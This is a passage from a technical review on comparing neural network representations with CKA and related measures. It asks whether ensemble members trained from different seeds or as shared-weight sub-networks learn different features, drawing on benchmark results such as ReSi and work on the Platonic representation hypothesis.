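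In a larger test on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, Cui and colleagues checked how often pairs of networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, the share of pairs that did so rose from 24% with CKA to 50% with corrected CKA. The improvement came from the earlier blocks. In the last four, no pairs scored significantly higher with either version.

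The correction also changes what the score measures. If two members both preserve differences in brightness, they share a feature that is already present in the pixels. Corrected CKA removes much of that feature's contribution to the score and compares what the members have added to the input. It is therefore more useful for testing whether members learned different things than whether they encode different things.

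### From pairs of members to an ensemble

An ensemble of $M$ members has $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 for ten members. The simplest summary is the mean score over all pairs. Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, also average over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{pw}}=\frac{1}{L\,M(M-1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m\neq m'}\mathrm{CKA}\bigl(K_l^{m},K_l^{m'}\bigr)$$

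Averaging CKA over all pairs of members can hide near-duplicates. Suppose four members form two pairs, with a CKA of 0.988 within each pair and 0 between members of different pairs. The mean over the six comparisons is 0.33. An ensemble whose four members all have a CKA of 0.33 with each other has the same mean, although the first ensemble effectively has only two members.

Hyperspherical energy is more sensitive to this. Once each table has been centred and scaled to length 1, it is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and CKA is the cosine of the angle $\phi$ between two points. The energy treats the points as particles that repel each other:

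$$E=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'}\phi_{mm'}^{-s},\qquad \phi_{mm'}=\arccos\mathrm{CKA}(K^m,K^{m'})$$

Smerkous and colleagues calculate this energy for each layer and take a weighted combination of the results. With $s=2$, a pair with a CKA of 0.5 has an energy of 0.91, and a pair with 0.988 has an energy of 41. The ensemble with two near-duplicate pairs has an average energy of about 14, compared with 0.66 for the evenly spread one. The energy is designed as a training penalty, because the slope of the cosine almost vanishes when two members are nearly identical, which is when separating them matters most. As a description of a finished ensemble, it has the opposite weakness to the mean, because one close pair can determine the result. Reporting all pairwise scores avoids both problems.

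Averaging over layers loses information too, because members may agree in early layers and differ in late ones. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) instead combines several layers before comparing networks. The method turns each layer's table into a matrix of probabilities for a random walk between inputs, where steps to similar inputs are more likely, and multiplies these matrices together. The combined walk takes one step per layer, so moving from one input to another is likely only if each of those steps is likely. CKA then compares the combined walks of two networks. Versions of this method achieved the best results in several settings of the *ReSi* benchmark.

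### What a reported score needs to include

A CKA of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the layer, the inputs, the treatment of image positions and a baseline.

The treatment of positions matters for convolutional layers. Take one with 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, and 10,000 test images. There are three common ways to turn its output into a matrix:

- Treating every cell as a neuron gives 32,768 columns and 10,000 rows. This keeps information about location.
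- Treating every position as a separate input gives 512 columns and 640,000 rows. Raghu and colleagues recommend this when comparing the same layer in two networks.
- Averaging each channel over the grid gives 512 columns and 10,000 rows. Two members that detect the same pattern in different places may then look the same.

For unrelated random data, the approximation above gives a standard CKA of 0.77 for separate cells, less than 0.001 for separate positions and 0.05 for averaged channels. CKA values from papers that treat positions differently are therefore not comparable unless the papers use debiased CKA, and even then the values measure somewhat different things.

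The choice of inputs determines which differences a similarity score can detect. On ordinary photographs of cats, a neuron that detects outlines and one that detects fur may have the same activations, so no score can distinguish them. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich address this with image inversion. They start with an image of another class and adjust its pixels until one network gives it nearly the same representation as a chosen target image. The adjusted image contains the features that this network uses, but not necessarily others that usually accompany them. If a second network relies on different features, its representation of the adjusted image will not match its representation of the target.

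The most informative baselines are pairs of untrained networks with the same architecture, and pairs of trained members with one member's inputs shuffled. Untrained pairs show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the data, and shuffled pairs show how much comes from having too few inputs. The untrained baseline has to be measured on the same layer and inputs as the main result, because it varies widely. The untrained baseline was 0.619 in Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, while Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other.

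## Do different representations lead to different predictions?

An ensemble combines its members' outputs, so a difference between their representations matters only if it changes those outputs. In trained networks, representational similarity scores such as CKA usually have a weak positive correlation with similarity in predictions, and sometimes the correlation is negative. The scores are therefore an unreliable guide to how much an ensemble could gain from combining its members.

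### How the last layer can hide or magnify a difference

In a typical classifier, the last layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations $h$ in the layer before it, plus a constant. With only two classes, the prediction depends on the gap between the scores:

$$g = v\cdot h + b, \qquad v = w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$$

Here $w_{\text{cat}}$ and $w_{\text{dog}}$ are the weights for the two classes, and $b$ is the difference between their constants. The network predicts "cat" when the gap $g$ is positive. If the activations change by $\delta$, the gap changes by $v\cdot\delta$. A large change perpendicular to $v$ therefore has no effect on the prediction, while a small change along $v$ can reverse it when the gap is close to zero.

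The four-input example from the previous section shows that the similarity of two members' representations does not determine how often their predictions agree. Member 1 encodes features $a$ and $b$, and member 2 encodes $a$ and $c$. When $a$ is three times as strong as the other features, CKA is 0.988. The members agree on all four inputs if both last layers use only $a$, but disagree on two of the four if one uses $b$ and the other uses $c$. When $b$ and $c$ are instead three times as strong as $a$, CKA drops to 0.012, but the members still agree on all four inputs if both last layers use only $a$.

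Two members can disagree even when their activations are identical. Suppose both have activations (2, 1) for an image and $b$ is 0. A last layer with $v=(1,-1)$ gives a gap of 1 and predicts "cat", while one with $v=(1,-3)$ gives a gap of −1 and predicts "dog".

### Networks that differ only in their seeds

The *ReSi* benchmark measures how closely similarity scores track outputs. It covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For each combination of architecture and dataset, two of its six tests use ten networks that differ only in their random seeds. These networks are much like the members of a deep ensemble, although some of the language and image models start from the same pretrained weights.

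Ten networks form 45 pairs. For each pair, the benchmark calculates the similarity of the final hidden layers and three differences in the outputs:

- the difference in accuracy;
- the disagreement rate;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full class probabilities. Apart from a constant factor, it equals the mutual information of an ensemble made of those two members.

The benchmark then reports Spearman's rank correlation between similarity and each output difference. A value of 1 means that outputs always differ more when representations are less similar. A value of 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that outputs tend to differ more when representations are more similar.

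The table counts how many of the 30 combinations of architecture and dataset gave a negative correlation, and how many gave a positive correlation statistically significant at the 5% level. For language models, it uses the activations that feed the classifier.

| Output difference | CKA: negative | CKA: significantly positive | Procrustes: negative | Procrustes: significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
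| Accuracy | 11 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 6 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| Disagreement rate | 6 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

The weak results for accuracy matter least for ensembles, because two members with 80% accuracy have an accuracy difference of 0 even if they never fail on the same input. Accuracy differences between seeds are also noisy. The ImageNet100 test set has 5,000 images. If two members are equally good, but one is right and the other wrong on 10% of these images, chance alone produces a typical accuracy difference of about 0.45 percentage points.

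In the other two rows, which matter more, CKA has a significant positive correlation in at most half of the cases. The sign can also change between datasets. For ResNet-18, the correlation between CKA and disagreement was 0.37 on ImageNet100 but −0.31 on CIFAR-100, both significant. The correlation also depends on which activations are used. For the same networks of the language model BERT on a test of logical inference, it was −0.01 with the activations that feed the classifier and 0.33 with the average over all words.

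No measure does best everywhere. Across all six tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For tracking output differences, the benchmark recommends Jaccard similarity for images, distance correlation for language and representational similarity analysis for graphs. Distance correlation resembles CKA but compares tables of distances between inputs. These are the median correlations with Jensen–Shannon divergence, with the lowest and highest values in brackets:

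| Domain | CKA | Procrustes | Recommended measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (14 cases) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.89) | 0.24 (−0.26 to 0.88) | Jaccard: 0.36 (−0.30 to 0.92) |
| Language (6 cases) | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.52) | 0.38 (−0.08 to 0.40) | Distance correlation: 0.45 (0.13 to 0.57) |
| Graphs (10 cases) | 0.15 (−0.25 to 0.58) | 0.28 (−0.15 to 0.70) | Representational similarity analysis: 0.20 (0.12 to 0.63) |

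Even the high correlations may be misleading, because each of the ten networks belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, so one unusual network can affect many pairs. If one network has both an unusual representation and unusual outputs, its nine pairs rank highest for both differences in representation and differences in output. The expected correlation is then 0.48, even if the other nine networks show no relationship between the two. CKA exceeded this in only six of the 30 cases. The highest correlations for images all come from one large vision transformer on CIFAR-100, for which CKA also had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in accuracy. One or two poor training runs could produce that pattern. The overlap between pairs probably also makes the counts of significant results too high.

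### Detecting which cue a network uses

Similarity scores do much better when networks have learned clearly different features. In another ReSi test, the experimenters assigned each class a colour and added a small coloured dot to each training image. They trained five networks on images where the dot always matched the class, five where it matched in 75% of images, and five where its colour was random. They then compared the networks' representations of test images with randomly coloured dots, where the colour did not help identify the class.

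A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The benchmark scores this with the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.29 because 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group. On ImageNet100, CKA and Procrustes both scored 1.00 for the same six of the seven architectures. For the seventh, CKA scored 0.87 and Procrustes scored 0.99.

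In the language version, an added word revealed the answer. The scores were lower in this version, with a CKA of 0.38 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.64 for BERT on film reviews.

The image results show that CKA can detect a strong difference in the cues networks rely on. But the experimenters kept only groups with clearly different accuracies on the test images, so the networks also differed in performance. Members of a deep ensemble usually train on the same data, and their differences are likely to be subtler. A measure can separate the three groups perfectly and still rank pairs within a group poorly.

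### Does comparing several layers help?

All the ReSi correlations above use only the final hidden layer. Khandait and Gerken applied their random-walk method to the same networks, but combined several layers of each network before comparing one network with another. The table shows results for the language models BERT and SmolLM2 on film reviews, and for three image networks on ImageNet100. "Best older measure" is the highest correlation among the benchmark's original 24 measures.

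| Network and output difference | CKA | Best older measure | Multi-layer CKA | Multi-layer distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SmolLM2, accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| BERT, Jensen–Shannon | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SmolLM2, Jensen–Shannon | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| VGG11, accuracy | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
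| VGG19, accuracy | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A simpler variant uses one layer but lets the random walk take two steps, so it also captures indirect links between inputs. For ResNet-18, this raised CKA's correlation only from 0.36 to 0.38.

Combining layers helped most with SmolLM2, but the image results were less convincing. The correlation between multi-layer CKA and disagreement on ImageNet100 was 0.54 for ResNet-18 and 0.32 for ResNet-101, but between −0.12 and 0.12 for the other five architectures. Khandait and Gerken describe their results on graphs as mixed.

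The comparison also favours the new method, because Khandait and Gerken chose different layers for each test and architecture. For BERT, they used five layers spread across the network for the accuracy test, but only the last two for the output test. They describe these as the most effective choices, which suggests that they chose the layers after seeing the results. The older measures were not tuned in this way. A fair test would use one set of networks to choose the layers and another to measure the correlations.

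The classifier receives only the final hidden layer, so earlier layers can affect the prediction only through it. If the improvement for language models holds up, and earlier layers do help to predict output differences, the ordinary final-layer score must be missing relevant differences in that layer.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt had found similarly weak links in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). Besides deleting directions from a representation, they tested whether networks trained with different seeds differed more in performance when their representations were less similar. Their hardest test used versions of BERT with different seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and measured performance by accuracy on two sets of unusual inputs, one testing antonyms and the other numerical reasoning.

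Khandait and Gerken repeated this test and report two kinds of rank correlation for each measure. On the antonym set, the higher of the two was 0.24 for Procrustes, 0.23 for CKA and 0.41 for multi-layer CKA. On the number set, it was 0.07, 0.12 and 0.20, respectively. An ensemble most needs its members to differ on inputs like these, but how similar their representations are on ordinary inputs poorly predicts how differently they will perform on them.

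### More similar representations, less agreement

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found that average similarity and average agreement can even move in opposite directions in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. This training alters each image to mislead the network, within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. In 2022, Jones and colleagues had proposed that networks trained in this way on the same task learn very similar representations, whatever their architecture or random initialization.

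Klabunde and colleagues compared seven convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet, with $\epsilon$ between 0 (ordinary training) and 3. As $\epsilon$ increased, representations in the last hidden layer became more similar by all four measures (CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and topology divergence), but the networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less often. Each comparison was between two different architectures, so the networks differed more than the members of a typical deep ensemble.

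Some of this loss of agreement may reflect lower accuracy. Between $\epsilon=0$ and $\epsilon=3$, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 62.8%, and that of a wider version fell from 77.0% to 66.9%. If the two networks' errors were independent and they never gave the same wrong answer, they would agree on 58% of images at $\epsilon=0$ and 42% at $\epsilon=3$. Klabunde and colleagues showed that the lower accuracies did not force the networks to agree less, but they also found that agreement rose relative to the range that the accuracies allowed. The fall in raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that the networks came to behave less alike.

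Their next experiment avoids this problem by using only networks with $\epsilon=3$. For each pair, they separated the images on which the two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. If different representations caused the disagreements, similarity should have been lower on the images where the networks disagreed. Instead, it was higher by CKA, Procrustes and topology divergence. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower, by less than one of the ten nearest neighbours.

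A possible explanation is that these images had small gaps between their top scores, so tiny differences in activations were enough to change the prediction. The higher CKA may also be partly an artefact, because standard CKA rises when there are fewer inputs, which would inflate the score for whichever group was smaller.

Klabunde and colleagues then tested whether the last layers caused the disagreement. For each network with $\epsilon=3$, they trained a new last layer on the ImageNet training set for 30 epochs and kept the rest fixed. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement. But they agreed with each other more often than the original classifiers of both the robust and the ordinary networks did, except in some pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. So at least some of the original disagreement came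 from the last layers rather than the representations.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that early layers settle first during training, leaving the last layer too little time to adapt to the final representation, though they did not test this directly. Another possible reason is that training a single linear layer on fixed activations is a convex problem, so different runs cannot get stuck in separate local minima. Similar activations should then lead to similar classifiers. The paper reports results for newly trained last layers only in robust networks, so it is unclear how much the same procedure would increase agreement in an ordinary ensemble.

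The pattern also depends on the dataset. For ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, only Jaccard similarity increased significantly with $\epsilon$. The results were more consistent for inverted images, which contain mainly the features that one network uses. As $\epsilon$ increased, representations of these images became more similar on all three datasets, and predictions became more similar on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Robust networks thus seem to rely on more similar features, even though they agree less often about ordinary ImageNet images.

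### What CKA can say about an ensemble

If two members have a CKA of exactly 1 in the last hidden layer, their activations on the tested inputs differ only by a rotation or reflection, a shift and a change of scale. Any linear classifier on one member's activations then has an equivalent on the other's, so any disagreement on those inputs must come from their output layers. A CKA of 0.99 does not guarantee this, because the remaining difference may lie in the direction that determines the prediction.

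A low CKA suggests that the members organise the inputs differently, unless a few unusual inputs explain the score. It doesn't show that the members disagree, let alone that their errors cancel. The disagreement rate and mutual information directly measure how much the members' predictions differ, and both use outputs that the ensemble has to calculate anyway.

CKA is more useful when two members often disagree, because comparing them layer by layer can suggest where their representations begin to diverge. Training new last layers for both members with the same procedure can show how much of the disagreement came from the original last layers. If the disagreement largely disappears, the members made different predictions, but there is little evidence that their features differed.

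## Do separately trained networks learn different features?

Networks trained on the same data from different random starts seem to share the features that are most useful for the training task. They differ more in weaker or rarer features, which add little accuracy on that task but can matter on new data. The evidence that networks share features comes mostly from comparing their representations. The evidence that they differ comes mostly from comparing their predictions or reusing their representations on another task.

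### Matching neurons between networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They treated each channel in a convolutional layer as one neuron.

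Some neurons had almost perfect counterparts, while others had no counterpart with a correlation much above 0.3. The share without a match above 0.5 was much higher in the later layers:

| Convolutional layer | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons without a match | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

These figures overstate the difference, because two networks can spread the same features over their neurons in different ways. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's activations, with a penalty for using many neurons. About five neurons were enough for fairly good predictions in the first layer, and about three in the second.

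Later layers were harder to predict. The lowest error was 0.16 in the first layer, 0.34 in the second, and between 0.38 and 0.44 in the other three. The heaviest penalty gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer, which is probably close to the error of a prediction that uses no neurons. Relative to that error, weighted sums recovered about two thirds of the variation in the first layer and less than a quarter in the third to fifth. The deeper layers may really differ this much between networks, but Li and colleagues warn that the prediction method may also have trained badly there.

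They conclude that the networks share a core of features, while some rarer features appear in only some networks. They also suggest that ensembles could drop duplicates of the shared core and keep the features that only one member has.

### Stitching, similarity scores and shared errors

Model stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another, also suggests that separately trained networks learn some of the same features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such experiments. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels could be stitched to networks trained with them. However,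 stitching can succeed even if the two representations differ in features that the later layers ignore.

These findings are also consistent with those of Kornblith and colleagues, who used CKA to compare networks trained from ten random starts and could almost always match layers at the same depth. But a high CKA score doesn't show that two networks learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found a CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Much of the similarity can therefore come from the architecture and the inputs, and in this case training made the models less alike.

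Separately trained networks also make many of the same mistakes. If two classifiers with accuracy $a$ on $C$ classes made independent errors, they would disagree on a share

$$d = 2a(1-a) + (1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of inputs. The first term covers inputs that only one of them gets right, and the second covers inputs on which they give different wrong answers. With 90% accuracy and ten classes, $d$ is 18.9%. Fort and colleagues derived this limit and found that networks from different random starts disagreed less than it allows. Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that convolutional networks with different architectures shared errors far more often than expected by chance. Shared errors may come from shared features, but blurred or mislabelled images would cause them too.

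### Do better models become more alike?

Huh and colleagues argue that models become more similar as they improve. They compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training methods and datasets, and grouped them by performance on a set of other visual tasks. They measured similarity by counting how many nearest neighbours two models had in common for each image. The better-performing models were more similar to each other.

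"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging toward one statistical model of reality, which it calls the Platonic representation. Its reasons include that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. If the hypothesis is right, ensemble members, which usually also share data and architecture, should become more alike as they improve.

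Much of the later debate is about how to measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large models have two advantages in such comparisons. Having many neurons inflates CKA, and researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, of which deeper models have more. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs many times, found the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and rescaled the original score $s$:

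$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction turns a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2. In comparisons of language models with vision models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they agree more on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

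Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend. When they applied it to the highest score among all layers of the LLaMA-1 language models, the trend with model size changed from 0.68 to −0.85. The corrected trend kept its original sign at layers chosen in advance. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes comparing minimum spanning trees, which connect all inputs with the shortest total length of links. It reports that these trees become more similar too and treats this as evidence of global convergence. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the evidence from comparing nearest neighbours.

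*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of inputs also affects measured similarity. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 image and caption pairs, but only 0.8% among 15 million. More inputs make the test stricter because the nearest neighbours are much closer, so small differences decide which ones they are.

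In the larger datasets, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. These pairs are a better guide to ensembles, whose members usually process the same kind of input. Their scores are high for such a strict test, but 38% to 65% of the neighbours differed. The paired models also differed in size or training method, so their scores are only indirect evidence about ensembles that train the same network with different random seeds.

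### Random starts and different functions

Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts made clearly different predictions. They compared these networks with variants of a single trained network, including copies saved during training and networks with weights sampled near the final ones. At the same accuracy, networks from different random starts disagreed more than the variants did. The difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

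They also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, which are OOD inputs. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions of five networks:

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Copies saved during one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian sampling in five main directions | 0.087 |
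| Gaussian sampling of each weight separately | 0.034 |

In another experiment, Fort and colleagues separated the effects of the starting weights and the order of the training examples, both of which the random seed sets. Varying either one made predictions more diverse, but varying the starting weights had a larger effect.

Ending in different basins, or regions of weights with low loss, is weak evidence that separately trained networks learn different features. It is a common explanation for feature differences, and *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes the members of deep ensembles as reliably ending in different basins. But reordering neurons alone can move a network to another basin, and Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks from different starts often fall into the same basin once their neurons are put in a matching order.

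Separately trained networks do make different predictions, but these differences may not come from different features. The experiments with retrained last layers showed that networks can disagree because their last layers use similar representations differently.

### Features that become useful on another task

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, tested representations more directly by checking whether a linear classifier reaches a lower loss when one network's features are added to another's. If it does, the added features contain information that the other network's features lack, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use.

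Whether a member gains from another member's features depends on the task. In the earlier four-input example, member 1 encodes features $a$ and $b$, and member 2 encodes $a$ and $c$. If $a$ determines the correct label, each member can classify all four inputs correctly and gains nothing from the other's features. If $b$ determines the label instead, member 1 can still classify all four correctly, but a linear classifier on member 2's features can do no better than chance on average. A classifier that uses both members' features can solve either task.

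Zhang and Bottou took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different random seeds and joined their last hidden layers into one list of features. They then trained a linear classifier on this list for each new task. The table compares the accuracy of these joined networks with that of single networks. iNaturalist is a large dataset of plant and animal species.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
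|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% |
| Four joined, trained together | 94 | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% |
| Four joined, trained separately | 94 | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |
| Ten joined, trained separately | 235 | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% |

Ten separately trained networks did about as well as the single wide network on ImageNet and almost 11 percentage points better on iNaturalist. The ten networks provide more features than the wide one, which could explain part of the gap, but four networks provide the same number and were still nearly 8 points better. The four networks also beat four joined networks that had the same architecture but were trained together as one model. The remaining explanation is that separate runs found different features useful for identifying species.

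In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) also found that joined networks from different seeds did much better on new data than a single larger model.

This is the strongest evidence here that random seeds alone can diversify features. However, a feature that is missing by this definition may still be present in the network in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. The experiment also gives a new classifier direct access to all features. An ensemble that averages the original networks' predictions may benefit less, because it cannot use features that their last layers ignore.

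Zhang and Bottou suggest that training keeps features that further reduce the loss and tends to lose redundant ones. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered it from 49.7% to 29.2% when they reused the representation for CIFAR-100.

### When one cue is much easier

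Networks trained from different random seeds are unlikely to learn different features when one cue is much easier to learn than the others, because networks tend to learn simple features first and often rely on them alone. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR. Images in one class have a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and images in the other have a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digit is much easier to recognise.

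After training, Shah and colleagues randomised one half of each test image. Randomising the digits reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance for two classes, while randomising the photographs left it close to 100%. Every network they tested relied on the digit alone.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, by contrast, a network is equally likely to learn either of two features, so five networks all learn the same one only 1 time in 16. If each network instead has a 99% chance of learning the easier feature, all five learn it about 95% of the time. Once a network classifies the training images well by their digits, the loss is so low that further training does little to make it learn the photographs too.

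An ensemble trained on MNIST-CIFAR would also underestimate its uncertainty when the digit and the object conflict. Given a 0 above a truck, all its members would confidently choose the class that pairs 0s with cars. Disagreement and mutual information would be close to zero, even though the truck supports the other class. Making the members rely on different cues may require changing the training method, such as by adding a penalty that discourages some of them from relying on the digit.

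### Comparing features with sparse autoencoders

A newer way to compare individual features uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions in another network's activations and describe each input with only a few of them. Researchers can train one on each of two networks and match the dictionary entries by how strongly their activations correlate. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both networks, and each entry has a separate direction vector in each network. If an entry's vector is long in one network and close to zero in the other, the feature may be specific to the first.

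Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, matched entries in this way and found substantial similarity between different language models. But the dictionaries themselves vary with the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that large autoencoders trained on the same language model with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

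An entry may therefore lack a match because of the autoencoder's random initialization, even if both networks encode the feature. Training two autoencoders on the same network, each from a different initialization, would give a baseline for the share of entries that match.

### Can one model predict where others diverge?

In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict which images three vision models would represent most differently, so the differences are not only random noise. The models were CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and a classifier trained with labels. For each ImageNet picture, they calculated how many of its 50 nearest neighbours one model had in common with the other two. They then trained a small network to predict this number from the first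 model's representation alone.

The correlation between predicted and actual agreement was 0.71 to 0.75, so the predictions explained about half of the variation. The calculation included the first model's own neighbours, which could have made prediction easier. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP to predict the agreement among three other models, the correlation fell to 0.58, or about a third of the variation. For pictures with strong random noise, the correlation was 0.39 even with CLIP's neighbours included.

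Crowding may explain part of this. If many pictures are almost equally close to an input, tiny differences between models can change which 50 are nearest. One can detect this crowding from a single model's representation, even if all the models encode the same features there. Across nine other datasets, inputs on which models agreed less also tended to have larger classification errors, but the average rank correlation was only 0.18.

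The three models differed in training method and data, so these results don't show that the same is true of models that differ only in random seed. If it is, members of such an ensemble would diverge mainly on certain inputs, and an average similarity score would hide this.

### Strong features are shared, weaker ones vary

These results fit together if the strength and usefulness of a feature determine how consistently networks learn it. Networks would learn a feature that greatly reduces the training loss from almost any random start, which would explain the shared core, the successful stitching and the reliance on digits in MNIST-CIFAR. Once the main features have reduced the loss, chance has more influence on which others a network learns. Kornblith and colleagues likewise found that two networks' similarity tables matched only on the strongest directions. The remaining features add little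 on the original task but can help on another, as with iNaturalist.

The pattern may be weaker in large models trained on huge datasets. Koepke and colleagues compared representations using only their strongest directions, then gradually added weaker ones. The similarity between vision and language models peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as more were added. The similarity between models of the same kind barely changed, so these models may also agree on many of the weaker features.

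Networks can also encode the same features with different strengths. Shi and colleagues analyse this in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only weighted sums. In the simplest case, it multiplies an input by an encoder weight $e$ and then by a decoder weight $w$. The reconstruction is perfect whenever $ew = 1$, so $e$ can be large and $w$ small, or the other way round. Training with very small steps keeps $e^2 - w^2$ at its starting value $c$, which gives

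$$e^2 = \frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}$$

Suppose the autoencoder has two independent inputs with equal variance. In one run, $c$ is 1.5 for the first input and −1.5 for the second, so $e^2$ ends at 2 and 0.5. In another run, the two values of $c$ are swapped. Both runs encode the same two features and reconstruct the inputs perfectly, yet their CKA is 0.47. More data would not raise it, because the difference comes from the starting weights.

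Weight decay removes this difference by favouring the smallest weights that work, which makes $e$ and $w$ equal in both runs. Together with Zhang and Bottou's results, this suggests that weight decay could make ensemble members more alike by removing redundant features and evening out the strengths of the rest. But neither paper shows this for deep ensembles, and several of the theory's predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on more realistic networks.

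## Do sub-networks that share weights learn different features?

The predictions of sub-networks inside one larger network can be about as diverse as those of separately trained networks, but mainly when each sub-network has its own neurons. Sub-networks that reuse the same neurons and only rescale them often behave almost like a single model, at least in small networks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the sub-networks' outputs, so it is weaker evidence about their features than some of the papers suggest.

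### Why separate heads learn the same features

The design that uses the least computation puts several output layers, or heads, on one shared body. Every head has to label the same image, so a feature that helps one head helps all of them, and nothing in training favors learning a separate set for each. With the body fixed, training a linear head is a convex problem, and weight decay makes the best solution unique, so fully trained heads would become identical whatever their random starts.

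*Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) tested this design on CIFAR-10 with ResNet28-10, a very wide image network. The heads made nearly identical predictions on all test images.

### How MIMO separates its sub-networks

Havasi and colleagues proposed an alternative called MIMO, for "multi-input multi-output". During training, the network receives $M$ different images stacked together and has $M$ heads. Head 1 learns to label image 1, head 2 to label image 2, and so on. At test time, the network receives $M$ copies of the same image and averages the heads' predictions. Only the first and last layers grow, which adds 0.03% to the number of weights.

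The images in a training stack are independent, so image 2 is noise for head 1. If a neuron's activation is $u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the strengths of some feature in images 1 and 2, then half of the neuron's variation is noise for either head. Two neurons that each respond to a different image give each head a signal without this noise, so training favours neurons that serve a single head.

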